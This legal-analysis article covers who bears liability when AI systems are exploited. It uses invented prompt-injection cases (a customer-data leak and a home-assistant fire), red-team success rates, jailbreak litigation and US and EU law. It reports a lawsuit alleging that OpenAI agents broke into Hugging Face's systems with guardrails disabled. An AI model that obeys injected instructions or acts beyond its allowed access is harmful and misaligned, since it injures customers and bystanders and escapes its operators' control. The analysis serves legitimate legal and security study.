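# Legal liability for insecure AI systems that are attacked

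## The question and what the 2023 workshop left unanswered

Legal liability for insecure AI systems concerns who pays when someone exploits a weakness in an AI system and other people are harmed. This weakness, called an AI vulnerability, may be in the model or the software around it, and it lets someone break the system's security policy, the rules on who may do what with the system. The loss could fall on the attacker, the developer (the company that trains or supplies the model), the deployer (the company that uses an AI system in its own product or operations), the user, or the victim, who bears it if nobody else pays. Most of the law for deciding who pays is older than the technology, though the European Union has recently rewritten some of its rules.

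### Two invented cases

In a hypothetical example, the data-leak case, a retailer connects an email assistant to its customer database. The assistant runs on a model that the retailer licenses from a developer. An attacker hides instructions in material the assistant reads, a technique called prompt injection, and the assistant follows them and sends out the records of 10,000 customers. The customers lose $2 million in total, an average of $200 each.

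In the fire case, a household buys a home assistant that controls its appliances. A similar attack makes the assistant overheat an appliance, which starts a fire that injures a resident.

In both cases the attacker is the obvious wrongdoer but usually the least useful defendant, since attackers are hard to find and may have no money within a court's reach. In the data-leak case, the other possible defendants are the retailer, the developer, and perhaps whoever supplied the software that links the assistant to the database. If none of them pays, the customers bear the loss. In the fire case, they are the company that sells the assistant, the developer of the model if that is another company, perhaps the maker of the appliance (which could have fitted a cut-off), and the person who set up the assistant and gave it control of the appliance. The injured resident may be that person or a lodger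 who never agreed to anything.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, divides security work among much the same groups: developers, deployers, tool suppliers, the third parties whose services an agent uses, and users. The Forum is an industry body whose members include companies that would be defendants in such cases. It calls agent security a shared responsibility, which is sensible engineering advice but doesn't much help a court decide how to divide $2 million.

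Claimants would mostly rely on three kinds of law. One is negligence, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others), failed to meet it and so caused the harm. In the data-leak case, the parties would argue about what a careful retailer does before giving access to a customer database to an assistant that reads email from strangers.

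Strict liability applies without proof of carelessness. Product liability is the form that matters most for AI systems, and it makes the maker of a product pay for harm caused by a defect in it. US and EU law define a defect differently, and some US definitions still consider how careful the maker was. Product liability seems to fit the fire case more naturally, since that case involves a consumer product and a physical injury.

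Contract law enforces what the parties promised each other. If the developer promised the retailer a level of security that the model lacked, the retailer may have a claim, though the licence may exclude or cap it. The customers have no contract with the developer, and the lodger may have no contract with anyone.

Both cases involve an outside attacker. In a jailbreak, the wrongdoer is the developer's or deployer's own customer, a user who uses an input to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A third party who is hurt would complain that the safeguards were too weak to stop that customer. Sometimes an agent (an AI system that uses tools to act on someone's behalf) also does harm without an attacker, for instance by carrying out a harmless request in a way the user never intended. The Frontier Model Forum discusses such accidents alongside attacks. The same duties of care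 are at issue in these accidents, but no criminal act comes between the company's conduct and the harm.

### How AI vulnerabilities differ from ordinary software flaws

What counts as reasonable care depends on what precautions are available, and these differ between AI systems and ordinary software. In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a program at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center brought together specialists in security, machine learning and law to work out how much they differ. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023) summarizes the discussion and describes four differences.

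Flaws in AI models generally arise from the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so there is no faulty line of code to find. A developer often cannot predict them before training the model in full, and cannot test every possible input afterwards. A developer might therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular weakness an attacker used, but this argument is limited because weaknesses of that general kind are to be expected. Musser and colleagues advised readers to assume that every AI model has some.

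Flaws in AI models can also be harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software, which a company can usually patch. Removing a flaw from a model may mean retraining it, which can be expensive, can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and rarely guarantees against new flaws. Sometimes no fix exists. Flaws in the surrounding system can be easier to fix, since a filter on the inputs may be enough. Musser and colleagues expected companies to leave more systems online with known vulnerabilities and to concentrate on limiting the damage. In a negligence case, continuing to offer a product with a known danger usually looks careless. But if nobody can remove the danger, the only alternative is to withdraw the product or the risky feature, and a court would have to decide whether reasonable care requires that.

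AI vulnerabilities also depend heavily on context. If a company keeps retraining a model on new data, a weakness may be there one week and gone the next. If many customers run their own adapted copies, it may exist only in some of them. A claimant could then have trouble proving what the system was like on the day of the attack. Ownership can also be complicated. Musser and colleagues pointed out in an endnote that the original model, the adapted version and the patent on the training algorithm may all belong to different organisations.

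Finally, people disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Wearing sunglasses makes a person harder for a facial recognition system to identify, and it is unclear whether that is an attack or ordinary behavior. Jailbreaks raise the same problem. In a dispute that SecurityWeek covered in June 2026, Anthropic examined a researcher's evidence of a jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5. The company concluded that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. A court deciding whether a model was defective would have to resolve disputes like this one.

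### How well the defences hold

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C concluded that prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection can. SQL injection is an older attack on databases that programmers can reliably prevent, because a database can keep data and instructions strictly apart. A language model can't separate them, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore advised companies to treat prompt injection as a residual risk and to make attacks rarer and less damaging. He added that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. This guidance is not law, but a lawyer for the retailer's customers would quote it. Six months later, Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved,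 OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that a researcher from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, still called it an "unresolved problem".

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the risk in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, using a public competition run with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The settings included email and home automation, so some closely resemble the two invented cases. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from the 2025 generation, and 8,648 attempts (roughly 3%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, since contestants could see far more of the agent's situation than a real attacker normally would. They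 also found strategies that worked across several families of models and about half of the scenarios. This weakens the workshop's point about context, because some weaknesses carry over between models and settings, and a developer would find it harder to call those unforeseeable.

Newer models do better. Gray Swan, the security firm behind the competition, built a benchmark from attacks of this sort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report published with the model in September, includes results on it. Against Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

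A 0.1% chance that an AI assistant obeys an attacker's email is nearly negligible for one inbox, but the attacker can send the same email to a thousand. If the assistants failed independently, the chance that at least one obeyed would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Independence is a rough assumption because copies of the same model will tend to fail together, so the attacker would more often get no victims and occasionally get a great many at once.

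Anthropic also reported tests against stronger attacks. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker practised on the test scenarios and then had 200 attempts at each. The browser test used fixed attacks, with ten attempts per scenario.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded, without extra safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with them | Scenarios breached at least once, with them |
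|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The company calls the coding test highly permissive and does not expect real attackers to do so well. Still, the same model looks nearly impregnable or badly exposed depending on the setting and the attacker's persistence. In the coding test without the extra safeguards, every successful attack went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a cybersecurity filter blocks a request. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The weak point was therefore a decision about how to combine models, which a claimant can criticise more easily than the contents of a neural network.

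These figures date quickly. Anthropic released a successor on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). As recently as February, persistent attackers had got through 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt in a computer-use test of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 with safeguards on, according to VentureBeat. The tests may not be exactly comparable, but the improvement is clear enough. Progress is not automatic, though. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported in November that training agents on more attacks had left them easier to hijack, and warned that a bigger collection of attacks may only repeat the same attack in different forms. OpenAI's August results for GPT-5.6, which TechRepublic covered in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), had low failure rates for attacks typed directly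 into the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, as the attack in the data-leak case did.

The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises companies not to rely on detecting attacks alone, but also to set fixed limits outside the model, such as allowing an assistant to send email only to approved recipients. Even if the model was completely fooled, such a limit could have prevented the data leak, and a temperature cut-off could have prevented the fire. These limits probably matter more for negligence than any success rate does, because nobody can promise a model that resists every injection, but the retailer could have controlled what its assistant was able to send and to whom.

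### What the workshop recommended

Almost none of this evidence existed when the workshop met, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the attacks participants knew of came from research settings. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry in the US national vulnerability database that concerned a machine learning model. This lack of evidence partly explains why the legal recommendations are so cautious.

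Participants preferred to extend and adapt cybersecurity law, and saw no case for regulating AI security separately. But US cybersecurity law is itself a patchwork, as Musser and colleagues acknowledged. Health data, financial information, government software and critical infrastructure each have their own requirements, while no general statute places clear security obligations on most companies. Participants therefore asked the agencies with authority over cybersecurity to explain how AI fits within their powers and to set concrete minimum security standards. Existing guidance was vague, and many agencies had given little or no response to a 2019 executive order requiring them to document what authority they might have over AI.

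The advice on criminal law was to change nothing. The main federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends largely on unauthorised access to a computer, which many attacks on AI systems do not require. But a new offence of "AI hacking" could easily criminalise legitimate security research, as people have complained for years that the existing Act does. Other laws probably cover the serious cases. Prosecutors could treat an attack that causes physical injury as endangerment, and one that causes financial loss as wire fraud. Prosecution would help compensate the lodger or the retailer's customers only if the attacker is caught and has money.

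Participants did not think it was time for comprehensive legislation on civil liability because, as Musser and colleagues put it, understanding of the law was "still too immature to know whether major changes are needed". Negligence, product liability and contract all apply to AI products in principle, but legal obstacles mean that US courts almost never rule clearly on who is liable for a security failure. Musser and colleagues' assessment was fair, but these obstacles weaken the case for waiting. Law matures through decided cases, so if the obstacles keep cases from being decided, the law may be little better understood in a few years.

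A majority of participants supported the recommendations, though Musser and colleagues stressed that individual authors did not necessarily endorse each one. Participants openly disagreed on some matters, such as how much companies should disclose about known weaknesses. Nobody proposed a rule for dividing a loss. The workshop also did not say what legal effect its minimum standards should have, a gap that later standards and bills have tried to fill. Under the recommendations, the retailer in the data-leak case would have had a government document to consult before connecting its assistant, but it could not have learned from them whether following that document would protect it from its customers' claims, or whether the developer would owe any part of the $2 million.

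## How a claim over an attacked AI system runs in the United States

American negligence law is mostly state law, so the retailer's customers or the injured resident could win in one state and lose in another. In every state, they would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation, and a kind of loss that negligence law compensates. In federal court they would also need standing, the right to bring the case. The best-known lawsuits against AI developers concern chatbot users who harmed themselves or other people, rather than prompt injection. Lawyers in the two invented cases would therefore have to argue from those suits and from older decisions about data breaches and dangerous products.

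### Standing in federal court

Standing requires a concrete injury that the claimant can trace to the defendant and that a court can remedy. A burned resident has such an injury, but customers whose records leaked may not. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself for a damages claim, and that every member of a class needs standing to recover damages. If 10,000 customers lost an average of $200, each may have lost about that much, or 1,000 may have lost $2,000 each to fraud while the other 9,000 have lost nothing so far. In the second case, most of the class might drop out.

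Customers could avoid this rule by suing in state court, where it does not apply. They may have to sue there anyway, since a class action under state law usually reaches federal court only if more than $5 million is in dispute.

### Duty to customers and to strangers

Because the retailer chose to collect and store its customers' data, the customers have a good argument that it owed them a duty of care. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer had to take reasonable care to protect employee data it kept on an internet-connected computer. But in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), a federal appeals court read Illinois law at the time as imposing no general duty to safeguard personal information.

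The developer has never dealt with the retailer's customers. A company is normally responsible for dangers that its own conduct creates, but it need not protect people from someone else's crime unless it has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The customers would argue that the developer created a danger by supplying a model that obeys instructions in strangers' emails, while the developer would argue that it merely failed to stop a criminal.

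Two sets of shooting cases raise a similar dispute. Seven suits by families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter to the authorities after her account was flagged for planning gun violence (Michigan Public, 2026). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also raised a free speech defense, which a victim's widow disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

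If the courts in these cases hold that OpenAI owed no duty of care, the developer in the data-leak case would cite the decision. The comparison is imperfect because the gunmen acted themselves after talking to a chatbot, whereas in a prompt injection the AI system carries out the harmful act, so the developer looks less like a bystander.

Duty is easier to prove in the fire case. New York's highest court held in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) that a manufacturer's duty of care does not depend on a contract with the injured person, and other states followed. A lodger can therefore sue the company that made the assistant even without a contract.

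### Breach and the Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard, Judge Learned Hand suggested deciding whether a defendant was careless by comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more useful to set P to the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the harm.

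Suppose the retailer could have had an employee approve every transfer of customer data. This would have cost $100,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of the $2 million leak from 10% to 2%. The expected saving is

(0.10 − 0.02) × $2,000,000 = $160,000 a year.

That is more than the cost, so omitting the approval looks careless. If approval had cost $400,000, omitting it would not.

Nobody knows these probabilities. At $100,000, approval is worth its cost only if it lowers the yearly chance of a leak by at least five percentage points, and fairly modest changes to the assumptions bring the reduction below that.

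| Assumption | Yearly chance without approval | Yearly chance with approval | Expected saving | Share of leaks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 2% | $160,000 | 80% |
| Leaks are less likely to begin with | 6% | 2% | $80,000 | 67% |
| Employees approve transfers without looking closely | 10% | 6% | $80,000 | 40% |
| Attackers rarely target the retailer | 1% | 0.2% | $16,000 | 80% |

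Published tests of AI models do not establish the chance of a leak in a given year, because they measure success per attempt or per scenario. If each attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, about 105 attempts in a year produce a 10% chance of a leak, while ten attempts produce a 1% chance. The two sides' experts would presumably disagree about the number of attempts, with the customers' expert estimating 105 and the retailer's estimating ten.

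The calculation also depends on which other precautions were available. Suppose a fixed rule that lets the assistant email only approved recipients costs $10,000 a year and cuts the chance of a leak from 10% to 3%. The rule saves an expected $140,000. Human approval could then save at most another $60,000, so it would no longer be worth its $100,000 cost. A sensible claimant would therefore criticise the retailer for omitting the cheap rule. In the fire case, a $2 temperature cut-off is worth fitting if it prevents a $500,000 injury in one of every 250,000 homes.

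Judges seldom ask jurors to do this arithmetic. Jurors mostly hear what a reasonable company would have done, along with evidence about industry practice and official guidance, and they already know that the leak happened. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, pointed out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to prove. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

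Claimants may not need to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. The inference is weaker for prompt injection, because even well-defended models sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. It is stronger against the retailer if the assistant had permission to send 10,000 records to an unknown address.

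### Causation when someone else commits the crime

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that negligence claims over chatbots and violence will probably depend mainly on causation. A claimant has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken care. The claimant must also show proximate cause, meaning that the carelessness and the harm are connected closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

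A claim can fail on the first point even when the defendant was careless, because the missing defence might not have worked. Suppose an approval step costs $50,000, but employees approve transfers without looking closely. Omitting the step is still careless, because it would save an expected $80,000. But it would prevent only 40% of leaks, so on these figures alone the customers cannot show that it would probably have prevented theirs.

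*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares such problems to medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain whether proper treatment would have saved the patient, and argues that courts can extend their solutions from those cases. Some states, for instance, compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, though courts have mostly limited that rule to medicine. Evidence about the particular attack may help more. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts treat an agent's interaction log as the main evidence of where things went wrong. If the log in the data-leak case contained a request to send the whole customer database to a stranger, a jury could conclude that almost any human reviewer would have refused it, whatever the average success rate of human review.

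On proximate cause, the retailer and the developer would argue that a criminal's deliberate act breaks the causal chain between their conduct and the loss. The customers have a good answer in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under one of its rules, a third party's crime does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. That rule fits this case because the retailer left out a precaution whose purpose was to protect the database from attackers.

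If the defendants reply that nobody foresaw this particular attack, the customers could use Lior's argument, which Yao discusses, that courts should assess foreseeability at a general level. That seems right for the data-leak case, given years of public warnings about prompt injection. Yao adds that general foreseeability helps establish a duty of care but doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties.

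California's AB 316 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law would be of limited help to the customers, because the defendants in an attack case would blame a human criminal rather than the AI system.

### Jailbreaks and *Raine v. OpenAI*

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the leading case on jailbreaks so far, although the user was also the victim. Adam Raine's parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. Their claims were wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Carrier Management, 2025).

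OpenAI argues in its defence that Adam circumvented its safeguards. According to Storyboard18, the company said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, and that bypassing the safeguards violated the terms of use. In their complaint, his parents also describe him getting around the safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, OpenAI also blamed "unforeseeable use" in its filing and pointed out that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

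The terms of use are a weak basis for a general rule about jailbreaks. They may count against a user who agreed to them, but not against a stranger whom that user harms. A company that prohibits users from bypassing its safeguards can also hardly claim that the attempt was unforeseeable. OpenAI's better argument is that a person who persists through repeated refusals makes a deliberate choice and at some point becomes responsible for the result. This argument should be more persuasive when the jailbreak took more effort, such as weeks of defeating one safeguard after another rather than a single rephrasing of the request as fiction. However, a ruling on Raine might not apply directly to other jailbreaks, because courts have special rules about responsibility for suicide.

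The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped it with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the group. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

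### Why financial loss is harder to recover

In many states, the economic loss rule bars negligence claims for purely financial loss, so customers may recover nothing even if they prove carelessness and causation. Courts usually justify the rule by saying that businesses can allocate such losses by contract, and that a single mistake could otherwise make a defendant liable to an almost unlimited number of people.

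In the *Schnuck* case, hackers stole card data from a grocery chain, and banks sued the chain to recover what they spent replacing cards and reimbursing fraud. The court rejected their claims, partly because contracts already divided losses within the card-payment system. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court allowed a claim for financial loss because the employer's duty to protect its employees' data did not come from a contract. The retailer's customers would therefore do better in Pennsylvania than in a state with a stricter rule. Their claim against the developer is weaker than their claim against the retailer, because they have no relationship with the developer.

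The rule hardly affects the injured resident, whose medical bills and lost wages result from a physical injury. Damage to the home is also recoverable. Only the value of the ruined assistant would normally count as economic loss, and its buyer could seek that under a warranty. So an attack that costs 10,000 people $2 million could create less negligence liability than one that burns a single person.

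### Product liability and the safer design

The resident can also bring a product liability claim if the law treats the thing that failed as a product. Traditionally, products are tangible goods, not services. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), another case over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot's developer go ahead. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it.

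That distinction favours security claims, because whether an assistant should be able to override a heating limit is a question about design, and nobody needs to treat the assistant's words as the defect. But *Garcia* was an early ruling by one trial court, which decided only that the claims could continue, and later procedural decisions have not settled the issue. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, while a related state case continued. The judge doubted that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

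The home assistant in the fire case is easier to classify as a product, particularly if the company sells it as a physical device. The retailer's email assistant looks more like part of a service. Even if it counted as a product, that would not help the customers much, because the economic loss rule generally applies to product liability claims too.

A claimant must then prove a defect. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. This test resembles the Hand formula for negligence, so "strict" liability for designs is much less strict than its name implies. California is more favourable to claimants. In some cases they can rely on what ordinary consumers expect, and in others the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

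It is easier to prove that the system around a model could have been safer than that the model itself could have been, because retraining has such uncertain results. The Raines' complaint takes this approach, alleging that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The resident could similarly point to a cut-off that other heating appliances already have.

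Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the maker's intended design. Claimants would then not need to propose a safer design. This theory might suit an attack that secretly corrupts the training data. It fits prompt injection poorly, because a model that follows an injected instruction may still match the design its developer intended.

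Calo also told Axios that, under current law, he does not expect judges to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least for technology the judges consider socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. *Garcia* does not really contradict this view, because in most states a design claim still depends on whether the maker could reasonably have done better.

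### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair and deceptive business practices even where private claims fail. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that weak data security can be an unfair practice. The data-leak case is well suited to FTC action because the economic loss rule does not apply to the agency and small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury.

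The FTC can also challenge false security claims, such as a developer's promise that its model is immune to prompt injection. Both powers apply regardless of the technology. In 2023 the agency accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of security failures that let hackers take control of customers' cameras, and Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

These powers have limits. The FTC chooses its cases, and customers cannot sue under its statute. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a "reasonable" security programme because the order was too vague to enforce. Vagueness is a particular problem for AI systems because specific standards for them are still developing. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use its usual route into federal court to get money back for consumers.

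The agency has so far paid more attention to other AI dangers than to attacks on AI systems. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* notes that the agency issued orders to seven technology companies in September 2025. The orders sought information about companion chatbots and children, not security.

Eight state attorneys general, who enforce similar state laws, went further and sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints also describe some safeguards as easy to circumvent and raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes. If a court accepts these allegations, exaggerating a model's resistance to jailbreaks could become costly even where no individual victim can prove negligence.

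### The Hugging Face lawsuit

One of the incidents behind those concerns has led to a lawsuit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On September 29, a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California state court. No outside attacker was involved, so OpenAI cannot argue that a criminal's act broke the chain of causation. The case tests what a developer owes to outsiders who never used its product.

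The group alleges that OpenAI disabled cybersecurity guardrails on its agents and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended. It also alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the claims rest on California's laws against unfair competition and unauthorised computer access. The group wants an injunction against such practices.

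The suit will therefore not directly decide whether developers owe strangers a duty of care in negligence, or how much they should pay. It may also fail before a court considers OpenAI's conduct. A private claimant under the unfair competition law must have lost money or property, and the group argues that it did because the incident diverted its work and resources. This requirement is a real obstacle, but California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

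If the case goes ahead, the evidence about OpenAI's testing could matter more to later claimants than the injunction. It could show what precautions a leading developer had available and why it switched some of them off. The retailer's customers would need to know the same things about their own developer. The day after the group sued, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

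## Strict liability and security duties in the European Union

European Union legislation now settles several questions that American claimants have to argue from older cases. The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes strict liability for defective products and defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Companies that develop AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive would therefore mostly settle the dispute in *Garcia* over whether a chatbot is a product, although it does not cover pure information.

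### Start date and national laws

The new rules apply to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national progress. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985.

Software complicates this because it changes after the sale. A product counts as new from the moment an update or its own continuous learning substantially modifies it. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a substantial modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way its maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a hazard. A home assistant sold in 2025 could come under the new rules if its maker later sends it a more capable model that can operate the oven.

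The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. About three months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs. Reed Smith counted twelve states with draft laws and seven that had taken only initial steps, and knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria had consulted on a draft, but no government bill was before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). At least four states have met the deadline, and many of the others will probably miss it.

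If a state is late in transposing the directive into national law, a claimant generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can, and a person harmed by the delay may be able to sue the state. In January, a resident burned in Vienna could therefore have a harder case than one burned in Hamburg by the same model of assistant.

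### When a vulnerability is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the effects of connected products, any ability of the product to keep learning, and cybersecurity requirements that are relevant to safety. The recitals, explanatory notes that guide courts, confirm that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective.

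Unlike in many American states, the claimant does not have to propose a safer design. This matters for prompt injection because nobody knows how to remove the weakness from language models. A company whose assistant started a fire could not win merely by showing that its competitors' models are vulnerable too. A warning in the manual would not be enough either, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. However, a model is not defective merely because a rival has released a more resistant one.

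It is still unclear how much resistance to attack the public may expect. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects courts to work out in their first decisions when software errors lead to compensation. A court could reasonably expect more resistance from an assistant that controls a heater than from one that recommends films.

### Who can be liable

The resident in the fire case could sue the company that sells the assistant, even if that company only put its brand on somebody else's device. The developer of the model may be liable as the maker of a component, a category that includes software and digital services that a product needs to work. If either company is outside the EU, as most leading model developers are, the resident can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the company that stores and ships the product may be liable.

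A component maker is liable only if its component was defective and made the whole product defective. It has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. The model's developer would argue that its model was ordinary and that the mistake was giving it control of a heater without a temperature limit. This argument seems strong as long as no model resists every injection, but weaker if the developer advertised the model as safe for controlling appliances.

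The appliance's maker does not become responsible for the assistant simply by allowing other devices to connect. But the lack of a cut-off could make the appliance itself defective, since courts consider the foreseeable effects of connected products.

Someone who releases an open-source model outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

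If several companies are liable, the resident can collect the whole award from any one of them (joint and several liability), and no contract term can limit that right. National law governs how the companies then share the cost. A small software supplier can have its customer agree in advance not to recover any of the cost from it, but the directive has no such provision for large developers.

### Attackers, users and jailbreaks

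The directive largely rules out an argument available to American defendants, that a criminal's act breaks the chain of causation. If a product is defective, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the company's liability, and the directive gives the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example. The claimant still has to establish the defect, so the parties would argue mainly about whether the assistant resisted attacks as well as people are entitled to expect.

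The victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate an award, for instance if the victim carelessly failed to install a security update. This could affect the burned resident's claim if the resident owned the assistant, but a lodger would normally keep the full claim because lodgers are not responsible for their landlord's updates.

The same distinction applies to jailbreaks. A user who defeats a model's safeguards and is then hurt may recover little or nothing, whereas a stranger whom the user injures does not share that fault. But the stranger may struggle to show that the harm came from a product rather than from information. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer would cite that case if a jailbroken chatbot had only given its user instructions,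 but the case would help little if a jailbroken agent had operated the heater itself.

### Proof and disclosure

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The court can require a company to compile material and present it in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets. The resident could ask for the assistant's logs and the results of the maker's security tests.

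The court presumes the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court presumes that it caused the damage. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

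Another presumption, which suits AI systems particularly well, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure of evidence. The claimant then need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. Claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is difficult. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland's and Sweden's draft laws dropped the word "excessive", which may make the presumption easier to use. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, because states generally may not be stricter or more lenient than its text.

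### Undiscoverable defects and missing updates

A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Finland does not allow this defence, while Germany allows it for all products except genetically engineered ones.

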